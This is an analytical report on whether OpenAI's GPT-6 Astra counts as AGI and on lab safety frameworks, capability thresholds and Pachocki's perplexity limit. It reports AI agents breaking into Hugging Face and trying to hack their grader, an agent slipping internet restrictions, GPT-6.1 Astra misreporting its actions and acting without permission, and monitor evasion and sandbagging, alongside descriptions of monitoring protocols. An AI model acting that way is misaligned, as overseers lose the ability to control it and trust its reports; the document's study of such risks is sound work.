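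Most people who ask whether AGI has arrived mean something more demanding, closer to the grid's "Competent AGI", which matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's headline results don't establish that Astra meets this standard. Astra scored about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Few skilled adults could match either score, but these tests cover two specialised fields, which are a small part of "most cognitive tasks".

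Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, uses the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. Whether such a system passes depends on how many weak areas the tester allows, which the grid does not specify.

As of early October 2026, Astra appears to have no published score on either of the detailed lists of mental abilities. But GPT-5's results on the 100-point scale of Hendrycks and colleagues show which improvements would matter. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks in mathematics, so even a perfect FrontierMath result would add nothing. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 22 were in the three memory domains, 7 in speed and 6 in visual processing.

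Astra's skill with computers may have earned it some of the points for visual processing, and its results on unfamiliar games suggest stronger on-the-spot reasoning. But if its score for memory storage is still zero, its total can't exceed 90 even with full marks in everything else.

Brockman would probably reject that zero. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that whether a system keeps memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad" of written notes is a detail. He cares whether it can learn from its user and adapt, and says that notes have worked better than anyone had reason to expect. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such methods as a way of hiding the weakness in memory, while the later DeepMind paper proposes testing the whole system, including its notes.

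The two sides could settle part of this with an experiment. A tester could correct a mistake in Astra's work on Monday, start a new session on Thursday with only the notes Astra chose to keep, and see whether it repeats the mistake. A system that passed many such tests over several months would have a practical form of long-term learning, wherever it stored the information.

### Learning unfamiliar games: 62.7% or 99.9%

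ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn new games without instructions. ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. Both runs used the same model weights. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower figure as 66%.

The difference comes from whether Astra can reuse its earlier reasoning. The provider's harness preserves that reasoning, while on the standard one, according to Entrepreneur, Astra restarts "cold on every step". If Astra infers on its tenth move that blue tiles open doors, it can apply the rule right away when its reasoning is preserved. Otherwise it may have to infer the rule again from its past moves, and each wrong guess uses up actions.

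The standard harness is the better choice for comparing models with one another, because it keeps everything around the model the same. Forlini reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so Astra's 62.7% is a large advance. (Entrepreneur describes Astra as "essentially tied" with its predecessor on this harness, which Forlini's figures contradict.)

The provider's harness better reflects what Astra can do when used as its developer intended. It is arguably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, says that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and had effectively reached human level on this benchmark.

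However, a perfect score on a customised harness can reflect the engineers' work more than the model's ability. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia reached 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% without them. TechRepublic doesn't say which games Nvidia used, and developers can tailor a harness to the public ones. The most important test of any harness is whether it also works on tasks its designers did not have in mind. If Astra's memory tools help equally with spreadsheets and circuit boards, it seems reasonable to count them as part of the system.

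The human comparison matters as much as the harness. TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scores 48%. If that figure comes from comparable games, Astra beats the average tester on both harnesses and falls short only of the more demanding baseline that defines 100%. The shortfall is also smaller than it looks from the 62.7% score, because the score falls with the square of the number of actions. A player who used about 26% more actions than the baseline on every level would score 63%.

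Neither result shows that Astra meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers every skill that people can learn. ARC Prize itself said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people from less reading. If the measure of efficiency includes everything Astra processed in training, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count, Astra learns far less efficiently than any person who plays these games.

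### "Powerful AI" and the length of tasks

Astra clearly has some of the properties in Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI. It can use most of the interfaces available to a remote worker. Brockman claims that it often does so "at superhuman speed", but that doesn't show whether it is also more skilled than the best people. It has also helped improve a known result on the gaps between prime numbers. This gives some support to the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, but only in mathematics, and Amodei's definition covers most relevant fields, including writing.

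Another of the properties is working alone for hours, days or weeks. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks many times. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, with a horizon of 16 hours and β equal to 1, a model would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 29% of forty-hour tasks.

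The hours measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the model runs. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so it can't reliably do two days' work.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

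METR can't estimate a model's horizon well unless the model fails many of the test tasks, and METR has few tasks long enough for a capable model to fail. Suppose it had only five tasks, each taking a person 20 hours. With β equal to 1, a model that solved three of them would have a horizon of 30 hours, while one that solved four would have a horizon of 80 hours. If a model solved all five, the tasks would set no upper limit on its horizon. METR's real calculation also uses shorter tasks, but results on those provide little evidence of how a model handles work that takes a week.

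As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for Astra. Even a reliable time horizon would mainly cover software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a week of office work usually involves working with other people and handling requests that change.

There is little evidence on the rest of Amodei's list. OpenAI's launch examples are about software, not controlling robots or laboratory equipment. Running millions of copies depends on computing power, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra is "a very large model" whose limited release would give the company time to add capacity. OpenAI's agents have worked in groups, most prominently in the swarm that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, but Astra was not involved in that case. Astra therefore fits parts of Amodei's description, but nobody has shown that it can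 match a "country of geniuses".

### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Assumption on which the verdict turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Attempts an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, as were much earlier models | That "general" says nothing about how well a system performs |
| OpenAI's charter | 42.6% pass rate on Snorkel AI's professional tasks; no published GDPval or Remote Labor Index score | No for all paid work; not shown for desk work | Which work counts, and whether a person may check the results |
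| "Competent AGI" in DeepMind's grid | Exceptional at mathematics and hacking; no comparison with skilled adults across most tasks | Not shown | How many weak areas a general system may have |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | No published score; GPT-5 had 57 out of 100 | Not shown; impossible if memory storage is still zero | Whether written notes count as memory |
| ARC Prize's definition | 62.7% on the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's context tools | About human level on this test; the full definition not shown | Whether the harness is part of the system, and whether training counts towards the cost of learning |
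| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Strong mathematics and computer use; no METR horizon; little on robots or numbers of copies | Not shown | Whether a system needs all six properties |

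## Readiness as safeguards matched to capability levels

OpenAI could decide how to release GPT-6 Astra without settling whether it was AGI. Under its safety policy, OpenAI had to answer the narrower question of whether the model could break into well-protected computer systems without human help. On 1 September 2026 it concluded that the model could, and two days later released Astra with its hacking abilities restricted.

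OpenAI's policy, like those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, relies on capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and commits to applying particular safeguards once a model has it. On this view, a laboratory is ready for a model if its safeguards match what that model can do.

### The case for separate thresholds

The strongest reason to give each dangerous ability its own threshold is that they develop at different rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels, and "High" in biology and chemistry. It rates Astra below High in automating AI research. A single threshold at AGI would have triggered every safeguard or none, so OpenAI would have had to either treat a very capable hacking tool as an ordinary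 product or impose its strictest rules on abilities it did not yet consider dangerous.

Safeguards also differ in which threats they address. Encrypting a model's weights hinders a thief, but it does nothing about a paying customer who tricks the model into writing code for an attack. A company that knows which ability is dangerous can choose safeguards suited to that ability.

Thresholds also require less agreement than a definition of AGI. Gary Marcus and Greg Brockman disagree about whether Astra is AGI, but both could accept the result of a test of whether it takes control of a browser. Setting a threshold early also gives engineers time to prepare. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out the safeguards, expert advice and security controls it was adding. A rule against releasing a model until its safeguards work gives a company a commercial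 reason to pay for them, provided the company follows the rule.

Thresholds have an obvious weakness because they cover only the dangers that somebody has listed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual loss of jobs could cost more than that and still fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that nobody can yet measure are also excluded, though OpenAI puts some of them on a separate research list. One of these is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

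Persuasion shows how much the choice of criteria matters. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of the framework but removed it in April 2025 and now addresses it through usage rules and misuse investigations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to handle some of the problem but argues that society could not cope with the most extreme persuasive ability. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025.

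### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". The framework covers three areas. One of them, AI self-improvement, is easier to discuss alongside the other companies' thresholds.

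| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems with nobody guiding it, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

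A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of using it. "Hardened" systems have strong protection.

OpenAI's biology threshold refers to "counterfactual" help, meaning help beyond what the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, could provide. If OpenAI used current tools as the baseline, each new model might look harmless compared with a slightly weaker one already on the market. Many small increases could then add up to a large danger without any single model crossing the threshold.

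Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Experts can investigate further through laboratory studies, outside testing or attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI tries to test with the best available tools and to use a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker would look for ways around refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since somebody may later find a better way to draw them out.

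Astra's four tests for High in biology show how this works:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

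Three of the thresholds correspond to roughly the 80th percentile of experts who took the same test. On the multiple-choice test, Astra's raw score was below the threshold, but it passed easily when refusals were counted as successes. Its safety training had made it refuse many questions it might have been able to answer. OpenAI therefore treats it as High as a precaution. Astra scored below the threshold on each of four tests for Critical. It came closest on a task about modified viruses of a kind used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

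Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs adequate security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The April 2025 version of the framework doesn't describe what would be enough at the Critical level, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified the necessary safeguards and security controls.

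OpenAI considers two ways a model could cause harm. A malicious user could exploit the model, so OpenAI may train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, or give access only to people OpenAI trusts. A misaligned model could also cause harm without a malicious user. In that case, OpenAI might argue that the model is unable to act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would stop it, or that the surrounding system gives it no means of doing damage.

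The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, a board committee oversees the decision, and no outsider has to approve it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

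OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it would revise the framework to bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment. Two weeks later, it classed Astra as Critical under the unrevised framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

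OpenAI appears not to have published the revision by mid-November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, does describe a changed procedure, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate document for meeting Californian and European rules. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

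### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies

Anthropic published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) borrow from biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. The October 2024 version set thresholds for AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. It then needed ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyber attacks but committed to studying them.

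Under that version, Anthropic carried out a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements to an existing model. Effective compute combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI later did something similar with Astra. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and a roadmap for safety work.

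Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version sets these levels for weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might escape human control. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind sets alerts below the critical levels so that its tests should give a warning before a model reaches one.

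When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind secures the model's weights more tightly and prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body reviews the case before release. For advanced AI research capabilities, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments, because a model that speeds up research can be dangerous before any customer uses it.

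### Thresholds for automating AI research

The thresholds for automating AI research are the closest these policies come to defining AGI. A system that could replace the people who build AI would presumably have many of the general abilities in other definitions of AGI, and it could help build a more capable successor.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
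| Anthropic (October 2024) | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates because of the model's use | Can fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at comparable cost |

Anthropic's higher threshold amounts to AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In the 2024 version, Anthropic measured progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year. This growth compounds, so two years' progress in one year means an increase of 35 × 35, or more than a thousandfold, rather than 70-fold.

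It is hard to measure how much of the increase is due to AI. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in a year when a laboratory also buys far more chips and hires many researchers. If progress would have been 1.5 times as fast without AI, then AI multiplied the pace by only 2/1.5, or about 1.33. But nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. A laboratory could withhold AI from randomly chosen projects and compare the results, but this would be expensive. It could also ask its researchers how much time AI saves them, but this relies on their guesses.

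Requiring the doubling to be sustained guards against false alarms, since one early release can look like a change in pace, but it also delays detection. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for three months before OpenAI declared its threshold crossed, the company would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI acknowledges this delay by calling the speed test a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent a leading one. Anthropic's 2024 version addressed the delay by counting projected as well as observed acceleration.

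Anthropic's higher threshold, a doubling of research speed, is easier to reach than OpenAI's, a fivefold increase. By Amdahl's law, even AI that works instantly has to do half of the work to double the speed, and 80% to make research five times as fast. Claude led 26% of the work in August, well short of either share, although AI assistance with the rest could add to the speedup. As of early October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have declared that any of its models had crossed its threshold.

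OpenAI found that Astra had not reached High, its lower threshold. On one test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had originally taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, but this was below the indicative threshold. Three days after publishing that result, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Both statements can be true, because an intern does less than a mid-career engineer. But OpenAI defines High by how useful the model is to its researchers, which a debugging test measures only indirectly. A controlled comparison of how much researchers accomplish with and without the model would be better evidence.

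### The decision on Astra's cyber capability

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in Astra's programming and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, limited access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

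OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, it described how it would respond to future warnings. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it covers. On 28 August, it restarted its largest training run, which it had held back until new safety requirements were in place.

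OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on 1 September. The evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but that score was unreliable because Astra may have learned about some of the test's software flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

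OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but did not suggest how to proceed. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

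Results from Irregular, an outside security firm, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

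It is debatable whether Astra strictly met the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's expert-led tests covered only a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's results don't supply the missing evidence. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which seems right, because an unnecessary delay would do much less harm than releasing a Critical model under weaker rules. Still, the wording is loose enough that a company under more commercial pressure could have rated the model High on the same results.

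It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. The company slowed work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It described many of those controls in public, though it doesn't appear to have published a general standard for Critical models. OpenAI could reply that it had set adequate requirements internally, and that until 1 September it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, not confirmed it. Outsiders can't check the first claim, and accepting the second would weaken any threshold that takes weeks to confirm.

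OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors Astra for unauthorised actions when customers use it with tools, although the model can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to.

The main restriction is on who can use Astra's full cyber capabilities. The standard version completed only 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders, Astra completed 92%, though it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. OpenAI planned to start Daybreak Blue with a small group of testers and open it to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful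 cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits will also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November.

### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version better than the first but "underspecified". Its main complaint about the safeguards is that OpenAI doesn't state how confident it must be that they work, so the framework commits the company to little. Two reviewers who agree on all the evidence about a model could still disagree about whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk if one accepts a 1% yearly chance of severe harm and the other accepts only 0.01%. OpenAI specifies what to assess and who judges, but not what level of risk is acceptable, and the people judging work for OpenAI, which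 wants to release the model.

A refusal rate doesn't translate directly into a level of risk. In published tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker with an independent 8.5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915^10). If a monitor caught 95% of the requests that got past the model, and its misses were unrelated to the model's, that chance would fall to about 4%. The monitor would add much less protection if a trick that fooled the model usually fooled the monitor too. A single successful answer may also be far from enough to cause a catastrophe.

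Defenders of flexible wording reply that any fixed number would soon be wrong, or would encourage the company to game the test. Astra's system card contains much evidence for this. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests because recent models score too close to the maximum for the results to be useful. In one biology test, a label in the test environment revealed how many right answers each problem had, and some versions of the model noticed it. A rule based on the raw multiple-choice score would have rated Astra less dangerous because it refused to answer. Developers could exploit such a rule by training a model to refuse test questions, without making it harder to misuse.

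These examples are a strong argument against writing permanent test scores into a policy, but a company could still state how much risk it accepts. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic system failures in airliners to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can keep that target while engineers change the tests. AI companies, however, couldn't show they had met such a target. Aircraft designers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to cause a catastrophe with a model like Astra, and each new model behaves differently from the last.

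A more practical step would be to publish a pass mark for each safeguard before testing it, and to explain any later change. OpenAI already publishes indicative thresholds for many of its capability tests, and revises them when a test is no longer useful. Its framework also requires staff to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. But OpenAI reported Astra's 91.5% refusal rate without a pass mark, so outsiders know that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but not whether it met OpenAI's requirement. Publishing the pass mark would reveal little to attackers as long as the test questions stayed private.

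## Readiness as conditions for further training

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test, and they also tried to hack the program that graded it. In September, another OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot during training, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have prevented neither incident. They also don't protect a model's weights from theft before release or limit how the company uses the unreleased model to develop its successor.

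A lab can decide not to release a model and still continue developing it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the company hoped to continue training from the same base model.

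By the end of November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted laboratories to show they were ready before training a more capable model or using it internally. OpenAI would base this requirement mainly on how well a model predicts text, while Anthropic would base it on what the model can do. Anthropic would also make laboratories wait before using a new model for AI research.

### Pachocki's perplexity limit

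Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the first of these ideas in an essay OpenAI published on 22 November. He wants laboratories to agree on a level of text prediction that none of them will train past until they can better understand and monitor their models.

He argues that pretraining gives a network abilities that nobody designed and that are hard to predict, and that later training draws out the useful ones. If surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, then progress in pretraining is the best general warning that more are coming. Benchmarks are a poorer warning because they go out of date. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests of GPT-2's day, and GPT-2 could do almost nothing on today's tests.

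The measure he proposes, which OpenAI has tracked for years, is log-perplexity, the average error in a model's predictions on text it did not see in training. Each token contributes −ln p to the average, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, so the tokens rated least likely add the most. A token assigned a probability of 90% contributes 0.11, one assigned 50% contributes 0.69, and one assigned 1% contributes 4.6.

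Log-perplexity also measures compression. An ideal code can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, so more likely tokens take fewer bits. A model with a lower log-perplexity could store the same text in a smaller file, which is why Pachocki describes language models as compressors.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
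|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive reasoning in a chain of thought |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki gives only the log-perplexities. The conversions assume natural logarithms, and the average probability is a geometric mean. GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens, while that of a future model in the range he describes would be equivalent to choosing between about two. Predictability varies widely within a program, though. Much of the code is nearly certain given the previous line, but a few tokens depend on knowing what the programmer is trying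 to do.

Small differences also compound. Over 100 tokens, roughly ten lines of code, the gap of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the mathematics model adds up to 15, so the newer model assigns the whole passage a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times as high.

The scores don't show which abilities to expect. Pachocki matched abilities to scores after the fact, for one company's models, and he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand what would appear at each level. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about OpenAI's graph, in a reply that appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a few earlier jumps. Pachocki doesn't know what will emerge there and says laboratories may not be testing for it today. He considers this uncertainty itself a reason to set a limit.

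He also thinks the next jumps could come quickly. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to the model at 0.76. Research on pretraining could change just as suddenly, perhaps in 2027, because people in that field have also overlooked simple ideas for years. AI would help with alignment and monitoring too, but he doubts it would help enough for them to keep up. So far this is mostly a forecast. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but the company attributes most of the improvement to long-term research and spending on computers, and a smaller part to automation.

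Pachocki asks laboratories to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range and how to look for flaws in the safety case for each one by the time anyone first uses it. He also wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what laboratories must achieve before exceeding it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS points out that he named neither the limit nor a date for it.

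### What perplexity misses

Pachocki lists four problems with his measure. The most serious one for setting a limit is that perplexity doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason at length greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet the time horizon that METR measures rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If laboratories had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score, it would have stopped hardly any of that progress. It might also have encouraged them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to exploit flaws in their tasks. Pachocki does want other measurements alongside perplexity, and this evidence suggests that any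 limit would have to rely heavily on them.

Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised in a reply reported by PYMNTS. This is partly because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. Another model predicts the whole file equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 800/900, or 0.89. The difference comes entirely from how the models split the text, yet it is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

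Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem but would not correct for differences in training data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, and Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could exploit this by leaving out training material that resembled the test. A shared test text that an independent body kept private and changed regularly would make this harder.

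The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out, partly because OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text. The small sample does limited harm to comparisons, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard file worsens all their scores. A more serious problem would arise if the newer models had trained on code that closely resembled the test, since their scores would then improve more than their abilities. OpenAI also changed how it splits text after GPT-4. If it didn't correct for that, the flat stretch on the graph could hide some real progress.

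Outsiders can't settle these questions themselves because they have no access to the code on which OpenAI tests its models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

Pachocki wants to use perplexity as a warning of new abilities. Such a warning is useful if it comes before the abilities do, even if it can't identify them. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. They are right, and Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, but the objection would matter more if he wanted to certify models as good at something.

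The remaining problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some of what programmers type is arbitrary, so no model can predict it perfectly. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 15%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score, so equal steps between limits would become riskier over time.

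Despite these problems, several independent researchers welcomed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. One of her colleagues was less sure it is exactly the right metric but thought it was much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would account for a laboratory learning to train the same model with half the chips.

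Mowshowitz wants every laboratory to publish its scores, even if nobody can yet compare them across companies, because the trend within one company's models is informative. He also complains that Anthropic, which prefers capability tests, had not named a concrete alternative.

### Altman and Brockman's two principles

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They also want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

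The limit relative to people goes beyond anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the reason: something vastly beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. Suppose no economist could understand an AI's reasoning about interest rates or find fault with the results, so the government always took its advice. Even if the AI were honest and its advice excellent, the government would no longer be making the decision. Altman and Brockman would let the limit rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

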